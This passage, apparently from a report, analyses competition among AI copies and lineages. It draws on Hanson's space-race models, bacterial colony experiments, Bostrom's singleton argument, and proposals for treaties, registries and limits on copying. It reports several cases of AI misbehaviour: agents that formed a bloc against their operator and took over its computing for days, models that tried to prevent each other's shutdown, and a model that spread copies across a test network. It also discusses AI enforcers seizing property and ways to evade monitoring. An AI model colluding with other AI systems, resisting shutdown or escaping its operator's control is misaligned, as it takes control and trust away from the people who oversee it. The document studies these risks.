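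Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, consider how the law could tell such cases apart. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can distinguish. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes will not deter Betty. If the twins care only that at least one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame, and the law has to punish both. The right unit of punishment is therefore the set of agents that share a goal. For AIs, that set could be a single conversation, every copy of a model, or a team built from several companies' models.

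An agent's goals come from its training, the standing instructions of the company that offers it, the user's request and whatever it remembers. Two copies of Claude that negotiate for a buyer and a seller have the same training but opposite requests. If copies of one model bargained less hard with each other than with other models, at their customers' expense, that would be evidence of a bloc that served the copies or their developer.

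Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form called an algorithmic corporation, which people would own and AIs would run. It would hold its own money and computing power, so its AI managers would have a reason to give authority only to AIs with the same goals. Corporations whose managers chose badly would lose their resources and disappear. The survivors would behave like unified agents and could be fined.

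This would create blocs based on shared goals, whether or not their members were copies of one model. It would also separate ownership from control, because people would own the corporation and receive its profits, but its goals would generally be those of its AI managers. Owners who could still replace the managers or cut off their computing power would keep final control, but only if they noticed a problem in time.

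The agents in the July incident formed a bloc against their operator's wishes and used OpenAI's machines for their own project for several days. But they had no hardware they could count on. Activity fell sharply after many agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them.

Shulman's war example also changes if people own the copies. A government with an army of AI copies could lose 90% of them and bear only the cost of the hardware. But the government would still have a strong reason not to strike if retaliation would also kill its citizens or leaders. Deterrence would fail most easily if the people giving the orders were safe, or if the copies were giving the orders.

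## Competition for unclaimed resources in space

To grow on Earth, a lineage has to rent or buy hardware from whoever already owns it. Nobody owns the planets around other stars, so the first lineage to reach them could claim their energy and materials and pay only for the journey. Expansion into new territory can't match exponential copying indefinitely, as Bostrom's comparison showed, but a race for that territory could decide which lineages own most resources.

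### How the race works

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asks what kind of settlers would be at the outer edge of a very long expansion through space. He pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed, a spacecraft that can build a colony from local materials, lands at an oasis. The colony grows for a while and then launches its own seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty one against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

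Settlers could have many different goals, but when a lineage travels slightly slower on average than its rivals, the rivals keep reaching the next oases first and taking them. After enough generations, the only lineages left at the front are those that, for whatever reason, move at the highest average speed they can sustain.

Let x be the distance from one colony to the next. Let T be the time between landings, including the years a colony spends growing before it launches anything. The strategy that stays at the front is the one that achieves

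the highest x ÷ T, subject to G ≥ 1

The growth factor G is the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the flight:

G = R ÷ (C × A)

R is the amount of resources the colony can use for seeds, C is the amount each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to arrive. If a colony has enough resources for 64 seeds and one in 64 arrives, G is 1.

Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of the remaining seeds fail every ten light-years. The table compares three lengths of stay for a colony whose growth speeds up and later slows down. In each case, the colony sends its seeds as far as it can while still expecting one to arrive.

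| Years before launch | Seeds | Distance (light-years) | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| 40 | 64 | 60 | 160 | 37.5% |
| 80 | 256 | 80 | 240 | 33% |

Hanson proved that if the risk per light-year is constant, settlers at the front wait until their colony's growth is slowing before they launch. A colony that launches after 20 years has the resources for only a short flight, while one that waits 80 years gains little from the last 40.

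Tougher seeds would be very valuable in this race. If half the seeds failed every 20 light-years instead of every ten, then on a 60-light-year flight, the longer of the two that started 40 years after landing, as many seeds would survive on average from a launch of eight as from a launch of 64 at the old failure rate. A colony would therefore be willing to spend up to eight times as many resources on each tougher seed.

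### Why only one seed survives

A cautious colony with 64 seeds might aim for oases 50 light-years away instead of 60. Two of its seeds would then arrive, and its lineage would double each generation. But the lineage's average speed would fall from 37.5% to 35.7% of the speed of light, and after 10,000 years the lineage would be about 180 light-years behind the front.

A lineage whose colonies can each expect more than one seed to survive can accept more losses in order to expand faster, by sending seeds farther or launching them sooner. Lineages that don't do this fall behind those that do, so at a stable front each colony launches many seeds and on average just one succeeds. This resembles Malthus's account of population growth using up the gains from a better harvest, except that here the surplus goes into faster expansion.

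Hanson's 2008 essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* compares space settlers to plants that scatter thousands of seeds to leave one successor. The figure of exactly one applies to a flat front. A spherical settlement has more space to fill as it expands, so settlers slow down a little to let more of their seeds survive.

### What happens behind the front

Most of the settled volume will eventually be far behind the front, so the front alone does not determine who owns the most. In the 1998 model, settlers who fall behind through bad luck keep trying to catch up. They find many oases occupied and send out more seeds in each generation, but they still lose ground. They also abandon places where growth is too slow. This leaves a large, nearly empty region where the resources that support fast growth are gone and much of the rest is untouched. Hanson compares it to a forest after a fire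 has burned the kindling and left the thick trunks standing.

The 2008 essay reaches a different conclusion by allowing a few settlers to stay. These settlers need only a tiny share of the resources at an oasis that has already launched its seeds, so leaving them behind hardly slows the lineage. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with fewer resources than an attacker would need to conquer it. The first settlers who stay can then keep their oasis indefinitely and send seeds to deserted ones nearby, and the region fills up. Who owns the region depends on how often each front lineage left someone behind. Selection at the front acts only weakly on that habit, so Hanson thinks the habit could be fairly arbitrary.

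Other lineages could also follow in slower waves and live on resources the leaders had skipped because using them would take too long. Hanson calculates that a second wave from the same origin that moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would have reached less than half as much volume. The two waves would have different niches, so competitive exclusion would not eliminate the slower one.

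### How much an obsessive racer gains

A lineage that wants to fill the universe with people leading good lives can at first race just as hard as settlers who care only about expansion. It can create those lives later, at each oasis that has fallen too far behind the front to affect the race.

The instructions for doing so would add very little to a seed's weight. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, a seed travelling ten billion light-years at close to the speed of light would arrive about four days late. Luck along the way would matter far more. Even that small delay would eventually decide the race if space were endless, but the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond some billions of light-years permanently out of reach.

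This strategy takes patience, since a lineage has to keep its original purpose through every generation without acting on it too early. Computers can check copied instructions for errors far more reliably than cells copy DNA, which makes drift in a lineage's aims less likely. The founders still have to specify the purpose correctly. An oasis can support good lives only if its owners don't need all their resources for defence.

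Spending early slows a lineage more, though the effect is small. If a colony in the table spent a tenth of its resources on good lives before launching, it would have about 58 seeds instead of 64. It would have to shorten its flights by 1.5 light-years, and its average speed would fall by 0.65%. Over 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, its lineage would fall about 650 light-years behind.

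### Long jumps leave little time for selection

Selection needs many generations. Crossing the Milky Way in jumps of 60 light-years takes almost 1,700 generations. If one design left 1% more descendants per generation than another, its numbers relative to the other would grow about 16 million-fold during the crossing, but only 2% in two generations.

Two generations of seeds might be enough to settle the whole reachable universe. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation spread across a star system or more could launch such a project quite easily. Sandberg (2018) summarises their plan in *Space races*. The civilisation would use a small part of one solar system to send a seed to every reachable galaxy, and each seed would then build more seeds and send them to the stars around it.

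The number of target galaxies depends on the probes' speed. A summary on the website LessWrong, *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*, gives 116 million at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) suggests launching between a billion and a trillion probes to allow for losses and for galaxies that astronomers have missed.

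Hanson explicitly assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one trip. If that is wrong, his argument about selection is much weaker. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now, so he did not present this future as likely.

Some stops would still be useful on the longest journeys, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at half the speed of light can reach a distance of about 4 billion light-years. By Sandberg's figures, stopping every billion years to speed up again extends that distance by 86%. The stops would give selection a few more generations to act on, though far fewer than 1,700.

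Competition could also favour probes that build copies of themselves in flight, from gas and dust along the way. These could arrive across a whole galaxy at once. An ordinary probe that landed 10,000 years earlier could have spread at most 10,000 light-years from its landing place by then, a small part of a large galaxy. But a probe can use matter only after bringing it up to its own speed, and near the speed of light this takes so much energy that the method may not work.

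### What speed costs

As a probe approaches the speed of light, the energy needed to go faster rises without limit, while the time saved shrinks toward zero.

| Share of light speed | Matter turned into energy per kilogram of probe | Years to cross 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 kg | 111,111 |
| 99% | 6.1 kg | 101,010 |
| 99.9% | 21.4 kg | 100,100 |
| 99.99% | 69.7 kg | 100,010 |

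These figures assume that settlers can convert matter completely into energy, and they leave out the fuel needed to stop. Even with a perfect rocket, a probe travelling at 99.5% of the speed of light has to weigh almost 20 times as much as its cargo before it starts braking. Heating also limits speed, however much energy settlers have. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cube flying through interstellar gas at about 99.7% of the speed of light would heat up to the melting point of iron.

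If a group converts everything it owns into probes and the energy to launch them, its top speed is

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light and f is the fraction of its mass that goes into the probes. Putting half into probes gives 87% of the speed of light, and putting in a tenth gives 99.5%. By this reckoning, one solar system's worth of matter could send about 540 billion tonnes of probes to each of the 10¹⁵ stars in a supercluster, at 96% of the speed of light. Sandberg concludes that the pursuit of speed would use up only a tiny part of what settlers could reach.

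In 2026 people were still arguing about whether a race would waste much more than that. Some hold that once everyone flies near the limit, rivals will compete by sending more ships, including warships. They illustrate this with two players who each own half of one galaxy and want a second. Each player's share of the new galaxy equals their share of the total spending on the contest. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with

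(0.5 − a) + a ÷ (a + b)

Each player does best by spending 0.25 of a galaxy, half of what they own. They then divide the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 of a galaxy each. If they had agreed to divide it without a contest, each would have finished with a whole galaxy.

Others think settlers can send an enormous number of probes at close to top speed with a very small share of their resources, and that spending more than this gains them little. The result of the example depends on how much difference extra spending makes. If spending has less effect, so that each side's share depends on its spending raised to the power 0.1, each player spends 0.025, or 5% of what they own, and the waste is a tenth as large.

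The critics also point out that Hanson never estimated what fraction of all resources a race would destroy. His model would still hold if the settlers used up less than a millionth, such as the starlight that shone while they passed through. One participant in the debate used to think that an uncoordinated race would probably squander most of the galaxy, but had lowered that probability to about 30%.

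### Who wins a race from the same starting point

Two groups that start in the same solar system have equally good technology, but one may own more of the system. In Sandberg's simplest case, the richer group wins everything by using its extra resources to send a faster probe to every target its rival has chosen. The poorer group could concentrate its resources on a few targets, but if the richer group sees this, it can concentrate on the same targets and still arrive first.

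The poorer group therefore needs secrecy or a better plan. Suppose the richer group has 80% of a solar system's resources and travels directly to a target 200 light-years away at 83% of the speed of light, arriving after 240 years. The poorer group could travel at only 55% of the speed of light, so a direct trip would take it 361 years. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To win in this example, it must gather resources for between seven and 40 years. The richer group loses only because it ignored the nearby stars, which it could have taken first.

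An early start may matter little over long distances. On a journey of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, going faster by one part in a billion shortens the trip by a year. A group that expects its technology to improve might therefore wait and overtake those who left sooner. Once probes reach the highest speed that dust and radiation allow, however, more wealth cannot make them faster, and the winner depends partly on luck.

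If companies or states entered such a race with unequal resources, one with a modest lead could thus end up owning nearly everything within reach. This would not require selection over many generations or a better design on the winner's part.

### Why distance prevents one ruler

Distant colonies are of little use to an owner who can't command them. Suppose the front of colonisation moves outward at 90% of the speed of light and is 100 light-years away when the government at the centre sends it an order. The order takes 1,000 years to catch up, and the reply takes another 1,000 years to return.

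Hanson thinks the centre can punish disobedient settlers at first, because its growing economy lets it send more advanced ships after them. As growth and invention slow, those ships lose their advantage. After that, settlers far enough away are beyond the centre's reach. An agreement made before they left might still bind them, as the next section discusses.

An interstellar empire would also have trouble gaining more resources than it used. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that conquering occupied places takes vastly more than settling empty ones. Sandberg adds that defenders who can turn matter into energy could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with nothing to make up for what it used in the attack. Destroying a colony from a distance might take less than conquering it, and a central power could threaten to do this, although targets that move unpredictably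 are harder to hit from farther away.

Crowding at the centre is unlikely to spread outwards either. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that a growing central population could keep pressing on the frontier only by building starships at an exponentially increasing rate. Shipping raw materials to the centre makes little sense because they weigh far more than the people who would use them. An overpopulated centre could therefore fall to subsistence while distant colonies remained rich.

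So a race could make behaviour at the front very uniform while dividing control among a huge number of colonies. The effective number of designs might be close to 1, while the effective number of independent decision-makers could be in the billions.

### Sectors in a growing colony

Bacteria let researchers watch lineages compete at a moving front. In *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation* (2008), Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues mixed two strains of *E. coli* that differed genetically only in the colour they glowed. They put a droplet of about a million cells on a plate of nutrient gel and photographed the colony as it spread over four days.

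The original droplet stayed a fine mixture of both colours. Outside it, the colony separated into single-colour streaks, a few of which widened into sectors that reached the edge. Neither strain had an advantage. Only cells in a band about 0.07 millimetres wide at the edge were growing, so few cells produced each new layer, and chance had a large effect even in a big population. In a colony that started with 5% of one colour, two small groups of that colour still grew into sectors that reached the edge.

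A sector disappears from the front when the boundaries on either side of it meet, leaving its cells stuck inside the colony with no empty space to grow into. *Life at the front of an expanding population* (Hallatschek and Nelson, 2008) uses a mathematical model to show that a straight front eventually has only one sector left. The edge of a circular colony keeps getting longer, which carries the boundaries apart. After a while this happens faster than they wander towards each other, so several sectors survive for good. In the simplest version of the model, the number of surviving sectors is proportional to the square root of the starting droplet's radius, so a droplet four times as wide leaves twice as many.

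The sectors resemble what Hanson calls threads, groups of related settlers who cooperate along a path of colonies, keep outsiders away and avoid sending seeds to the same oasis. Bacteria near the edge mostly have relatives as neighbours, and *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* describes this separation as favouring cooperation. A sample from one part of the front would contain a single lineage, although the whole front could have many.

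#### When one sector is faster

A faster strain's sector widens as the colony grows. Hallatschek and Nelson find that the sector's opening angle is proportional to the square root of the strain's advantage, so quadrupling the advantage doubles the angle.

The geometry of a circular front shows how long a faster lineage would need to surround the others. Suppose it starts at one point when the front has radius r₀ and moves faster than its rivals by a fraction s. By the time their front has radius r, the fast lineage has spread around the circle in each direction by an angle of

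√((1 + s)² − 1) × ln(r ÷ r₀)

measured in radians. It has surrounded the others when this reaches π, or 180 degrees. The table applies the formula to a flat disc that grows from a radius of 10 light-years to 50,000, about that of the Milky Way.

| Speed advantage | Share of the front at 50,000 light-years | Growth in radius needed to surround the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | more than 10³⁰-fold |
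| 1% | 38% | 4 billion-fold |
| 5% | 87% | 18,000-fold |
| 10% | 100% | 950-fold |

A lineage that was 10% faster would surround the others well before it had crossed the galaxy, but one that was 1% faster would run out of reachable space first. The settlers who spent a tenth of their resources on good lives before launching would lose about 31% of the front to a faster rival that spent nothing on good lives. So the fastest lineage, which has the front to itself in Hanson's long-run result, may have to share it unless its advantage is large. The slower lineages would also keep everything they had already settled.

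Faster spreaders do not always win at the boundaries, either. *Slow expanders invade by forming dented fronts in microbial colonies* (Lee, Gore and Korolev, 2022) reports a mutant that spread more slowly than its ancestor when each grew alone but displaced it when they grew together. It did so even when the two started in separate sectors, because it won the local competition where they met. Similarly, settlers who moved more slowly could gain ground if they were good at taking their neighbours' oases. They would have fewer opportunities to do this if, as Hanson assumes, defence takes far fewer resources than conquest.

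#### When sectors would not form

Sectors form because a bacterium's offspring stay next to it. Settlers making short hops would produce a similar pattern, but seeds that could fly over thousands of occupied oases would mix the lineages again. Space also has three dimensions, and few experiments have used colonies that grow in all three. In one, García Vázquez, Mitarai and Jauffred (2024) grew two glowing strains of *E. coli* inside a gel (*Genetic mixing and demixing on expanding spherical frontiers*).

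If settlers can launch directly at every reachable galaxy, the important divisions among them arise before launch. Four groups that each controlled a quarter of the launches could agree on separate targets, and their four lineages would spread through the universe in equal numbers. If one group controlled all the launches, every colony would descend from its design. That group could choose the colonies' original purposes but could not revise them after launch.

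## Whether property rights, alliances or a single authority can restrain selection

Before anyone launches such probes, people could change which lineages do well. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom argued that only a singleton could do this for long. Hanson thinks property law and contracts can deliver most of the benefits that others expect from closer unity. Other writers suggest treaties, or defences so strong that a slow-growing group could ignore its rivals.

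### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Bostrom worried about the future of what he called eudaemonic agents, conscious beings that do some things for their own sake, such as dancing, joking or bringing up children. If lineages that give all this up get more work out of the same hardware, eudaemonic lineages may die out or survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

A society could try to stop more efficient lineages from arising. Random copying errors are easy to prevent, since a computer can check that a copy matches the original before running it. But minds also change when they learn, add new abilities or borrow parts from other minds, and nobody can foresee every result. Bostrom suggested that an upload could give a trusted copy of itself the power to reverse changes that turned out badly. To rule out unwanted changes completely, a society might have to ban experiments and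 improvements, which he thought undesirable in itself. Even a ban would come too late, because some people already alive would copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

The remaining option is to change what competition rewards. In the earlier example of bidding for chips, a copy in lineage A earned $5 an hour on one chip. A larger copy earned $12 an hour but needed three chips, so it could pay only $4 per chip and lost its hardware. Suppose the larger copies are the eudaemonic ones, and the government charges $2 an hour for each running copy, whatever its size. Lineage A can then pay at most $3 for a chip, while the larger copies can pay $3.33, so A loses its hardware instead. Bostrom thought it misleading to say that such policies help the unfit, because laws always help decide which types are fit.

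He preferred taxes and subsidies to a ban on the more efficient workers, because those workers could make everyone richer as long as they left enough room for eudaemonic beings. He also doubted that eudaemonic beings could pay for their own survival in a free market. Powerful rivals might rob them, by force or by getting governments to pass favourable laws. Their own descendants might lose interest in everything except growth. If a million people want such beings to exist in the distant future, each may leave the cost to the others.

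A single country could adopt these taxes, but it would produce less than countries that didn't. Shulman imagined em economies that double within weeks. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and one doubles its output every four weeks while the other, slowed by its taxes, takes five. After a year, the second country produces only 14% of their combined output. Its taxes have stopped selection among its own lineages, but competition between countries now selects against the country as a whole. A government that foresaw this might drop the taxes before it fell behind.

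A singleton has no rivals, so it can accept the lost output without being outcompeted. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of leading powers. Bostrom also included a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A singleton could leave most decisions to its members and let them compete within its rules, so there could still be many lineages and owners.

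However, Bostrom warned that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. The weakest step in his argument is probably the claim that a country that falls behind will give in. In the example, the slower country's output still grows more than 1,300-fold in a year. If the faster country cannot conquer it, the slower country loses only its share of total output.

### Alliances that nobody can leave

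Bostrom also considered what would happen if property rights broke down and lineages fought over resources. Ecology suggests that less efficient lineages would die out, but plants and animals can't negotiate. Advanced agents might be able to commit permanently to an alliance and prove that they have, perhaps by letting their partners scan their minds.

Suppose two coalitions each have 45% of the world's military strength, and a group of eudaemonic lineages has the other 10%. Whichever coalition recruits the group will probably win, so the group can demand permanent protection in return for joining. Its partners no longer need it after the victory, but they cannot go back on the deal, so less efficient members can survive in the winning alliance.

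The group's bargaining power depends on timing. If one coalition already had 70% of the strength, it would have no reason to offer anything. Bostrom regarded the winning alliance as a kind of singleton and thought it better to create one by agreement than to fight a war first.

### Hanson's case for property rights and contracts

In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that people already have cheap ways to get most of the gains that Shulman expected from superorganisms. For example, farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them, and have lost out to others who used land better. Property rights and trade created this pressure to use land well without any shared loyalty.

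Copying makes contracts easier to use, because an em can accept the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, and the copy will remember agreeing. For example, an em lawyer might agree that each copy will start with a month's rent and end when it can no longer pay for hardware. Hanson expected some selection for ems who accept such deals peacefully, but much less than would be needed to make ems devoted to a superorganism.

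He added that copies who shared all their values would still need property law to stop other ems from robbing or enslaving them. Once courts and police exist, applying the same rules among copies of one em takes little extra effort, while keeping the copies' values identical could take far more.

Hanson's arrangement addresses Shulman's argument about cooperation better than it addresses Bostrom's argument about selection. Secure property would let a eudaemonic lineage keep its data centre forever, but its share of the world's wealth would still shrink if its rivals reinvested more. A contract that ends copies when they can't pay also favours the lineages that earn the most. The arrangement could therefore preserve many independent owners while selection continued among the workers.

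### When AI copies enforce the law

Someone has to enforce property rights. Suppose people own all the chips, energy sites and model weights, but AI copies guard the data centres, keep the ownership records and staff the police. The owners keep their property only as long as these copies obey the law.

A defender of Hanson's view could reply that AIs would have a reason to uphold property law because they would benefit from it too. But enforcers can rob one group of owners and still protect the rest. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their land, and the families who later bought much of it held it securely under English law. AIs could similarly honour contracts with each other while ending human ownership. Copies that earn only their running cost would also have little property to lose.

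In this case, Hanson's argument therefore also requires that someone other than the enforcers can stop or replace them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, recommend that several groups in society jointly supervise and control any AI police or military force, to prevent coups.

Suppose a country divides its policing among three AI forces, and each has a 5% chance of turning against the owners within ten years. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three turn is about 1 in 8,000. If all three run the same model and the fault lies in it, the chance could be as high as 1 in 20. Variety in design therefore helps to keep control divided. But independent failures also raise the chance that at least one force turns to 14%, so the other two have to be strong enough to stop it. The experiments in which models tried to prevent each other's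 shutdown give some reason to doubt that failures would be independent.

Bostrom and Shulman point out that faster change could make revolutions and seizures of property far more frequent in a digital society. If a country now has one such upheaval a century and events speed up a hundredfold, it would have one every year, and a person's savings would have to survive dozens. Attackers would also have more to gain, because they could replace a digital population by hacking and put its hardware to work, whereas a massacre destroys a human economy.

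### Three ways to avoid a future that nobody chose

Bostrom's argument leaves a choice between a singleton and uncontrolled selection. Assadi considers more possibilities in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Farming may be a past example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land supported more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory.

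Assadi argues that any of three conditions could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Independent states could coordinate closely enough to do the same. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each group could live as it liked and ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

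where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who puts each one at 50% has to accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. To get this minimum below 1%, they would have to put all three at about 21%. The true chance could be higher than the minimum, because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition. It could also be lower if people might die out or lose control to AIs first.

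One route to a world government is conquest by a country whose economy suddenly grows much faster than the others. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. The 95% figure looks too high, because Britain's output relative to the rest of the world rose about 17-fold, and the same rise would take a country from 15% to about 75%. A lead of that size might not be enough for conquest, since even a poor country with nuclear weapons can deter a much richer one.

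Coordination without a ruler has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones and could see if somebody cheated. Cheating would be harder to see among AI copies than among fishing boats.

### Treaties policed by joint teams of copies

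Shulman proposed that rival powers monitor each other through joint inspection teams. Suppose two states, each run by copies of a different em, agree to limit dangerous research. Neither wants the other's inspectors in its laboratories, because they could steal military secrets. A joint team would include copies from both states, running inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. All members would see the same information, and any one could raise the alarm alone.

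The inspectors could send only short, public messages, which would leave little room for secret codes. The states would also regularly reset them to an earlier saved version, so that they forgot what they had seen. A state could then let inspectors in without revealing information that would help a future attack.

These teams could gradually unite many states under one authority. Two states that sign a treaty on one technology remain independent in everything else. But if they add rules on weapons, copying and space settlement and let the joint teams enforce them, neither can act alone on the matters that determine which state gets ahead. Other states can join in the same way, and Shulman thought the result could be a global singleton. He saw both benefit and danger in this, since the same methods could protect a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian government permanent.

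The plan works only if each side can trust the shared software. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which entrants hid faults in software for checking nuclear weapons before a country dismantled them. The program was supposed to compare an object with a genuine weapon and report only "yes" or "no". The winning entry looked harmless, but it changed how much of the data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as genuine. A country could have used the program to get credit for dismantling weapons while destroying only fakes.

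Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AIs that rivals would build to enforce an agreement. If the less skilled side builds the bot and the more skilled side checks it, neither can easily hide a fault from the other. But this arrangement fails if the less skilled side cannot build a good enough bot.

A treaty also needs a penalty. Assadi discusses a proposal that countries deposit money when they sign and lose it if they cheat. If a country could gain $50 billion by secretly running extra copies and had a 25% chance of getting caught, the deposit would have to exceed $200 billion to deter it. If joint teams raised the chance to 90%, about $56 billion would be enough. Whoever held the money would have to be able to refuse a powerful country that demanded it back.

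### Values that make bargaining impossible

Treaties help when everyone would prefer to avoid a contest. Two countries in an arms race, for example, would both be better off with fewer weapons, so both have a reason to look for an agreement. In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated such contests from a harder problem, which is that some values may be a disadvantage in any competition, even when nobody wastes anything (Carlsmith 2025, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*).

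A common reply is that a group with good values can do whatever its rivals do until it has won, and then use its resources as it likes. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The patient settlers in the previous section relied on this assumption.

Carlsmith gives several reasons a group could fail to match a rival by copying its strategy. A group that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a rival that does both. A group that wants to protect people has something fragile to defend. A group that doesn't care what its descendants will want doesn't have to spend resources on keeping their values stable. His most worrying case is a lineage that wants only to grow, which he compares to locusts. It might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster, while a group that wanted to use the galaxy would not. The second group cannot offer the lineage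 a deal to slow down, because the lineage wants nothing except growth.

How much this matters depends partly on whether slower lineages can defend what they hold. A commenter replying to Carlsmith on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and guessed that leaving such lineages completely alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people are about space warfare, and no one has evidence from an actual case.

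If defence is not strong enough, the remaining remedy is to stop people from creating such lineages or to limit their growth. Carlsmith finds this frightening because whoever can suppress a dangerous newcomer can also suppress a harmless competitor, as guilds and monopolies have done, or stop all change. He also thinks that a world of growth-obsessed lineages might have some value, since the lineages would need great intelligence and might be conscious. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition.

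### Limits on copying

Governments could restrain selection more directly by limiting copies. In the contract-review example, unrestricted copying leads to 256,000 copies when hardware costs $2 an hour. The table compares a rule that only requires owners to register their copies with ways of cutting that number to 64,000. With 64,000 copies, an hour's work sells for $4, so somebody receives $2 an hour per copy above the hardware cost.

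| Policy | Copies | Price of an hour's work | Who receives the extra $128,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration only | 256,000 | $2 | There is no extra income |
| Quota of 64,000 free permits | 64,000 | $4 | Permit holders |
| Tax of $2 an hour per copy | 64,000 | $4 | The government |
| Limit of 64,000 chips | 64,000 | $4 | Chip owners |

The copies earn only their running cost in every row. The policies differ in who gains income and who gains control over the copies.

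#### Registration

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that owners register every AI agent, including each copy an agent makes of itself. The paper promotes its own registration system, in which an owner decides in advance how many copies an agent may make and for how many generations. If each agent may make ten copies, three generations produce 1,110 copies and six produce more than a million, so the system also allows owners to set limits for a whole group of agents.

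Registration need not reduce the number of independent powers, because owners still control their copies. But if businesses refuse to deal with unregistered agents, whoever runs the registry can shut an owner out of the economy. A single worldwide registry would have far more power than dozens of national ones.

Existing rules are much narrower. The EU's AI Act requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems in a public database, though the EU has postponed the Act's duties for such systems until at least December 2027. In July 2026 New South Wales began requiring its government agencies to register every use of AI. Neither rule requires anyone to count running copies. Blycha and colleagues also describe Kevin Werbach's proposal for three levels of registration, from a simple identifier to a full record backed by money that the owner would forfeit if the agent did harm.

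#### Quotas and taxes

A quota's effect on power depends on what it limits. If no lineage may have more than 10% of the copies, the effective number of lineages is at least 10, but one company could own them all. A limit on the total number of copies does not protect variety, and if owners can trade permits, the richest can buy most of them.

Bostrom and Shulman give a political reason for some limit on copying. If copies could vote, a party could create supporters on demand. Doubling an electorate of 50 million by running 50 million copies for one hour on election day would cost $100 million, at $2 per copy. A country would have to regulate copying or give up the rule of one vote per person.

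A tax moves income from private owners to governments without changing the number of governments. Owners can avoid it by moving their copies to a country that taxes them less, a weakness Bostrom saw in any local policy. A minimum tax agreed by treaty would prevent this only if all the major computing countries joined and could check each other's data centres.

#### Control of computing power

Every copy needs hardware to run on, so a government that controls the hardware can limit copies without knowing who made them. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to monitor even privately owned computers that can run digital minds. They suggest an AI inspector that would see everything on a machine, report only whether a crime was taking place and then erase its memory. Müller and colleagues' proposal for complete central control of AI reproduction would probably require similar monitoring.

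Governments already use chips to exert power over each other. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Although the aim was not to prevent Malthusian competition, such a rule lets one country influence how many copies another can run, at least until the other makes enough chips of its own. Companies are developing controls too. According to Blycha and colleagues, a safety platform that Nvidia launched in September 2026 confines each agent to a closed environment and can use separate hardware to isolate one that tries to leave. This gives the operator more control over its copies but does not limit how many it may run.

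Controls on large data centres could miss copies on smaller machines. Blycha and colleagues report an October 2026 test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers in a small network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the computers trivially easy to break into, so the test measured the model's ability to set up working copies, not its ability to defeat real security. If such copies became common, a government that relied on hardware controls would have to watch many more machines. Control of hardware could concentrate power more than any of these other limits, because it might require one authority, or a close alliance, to inspect almost every computer in the world.
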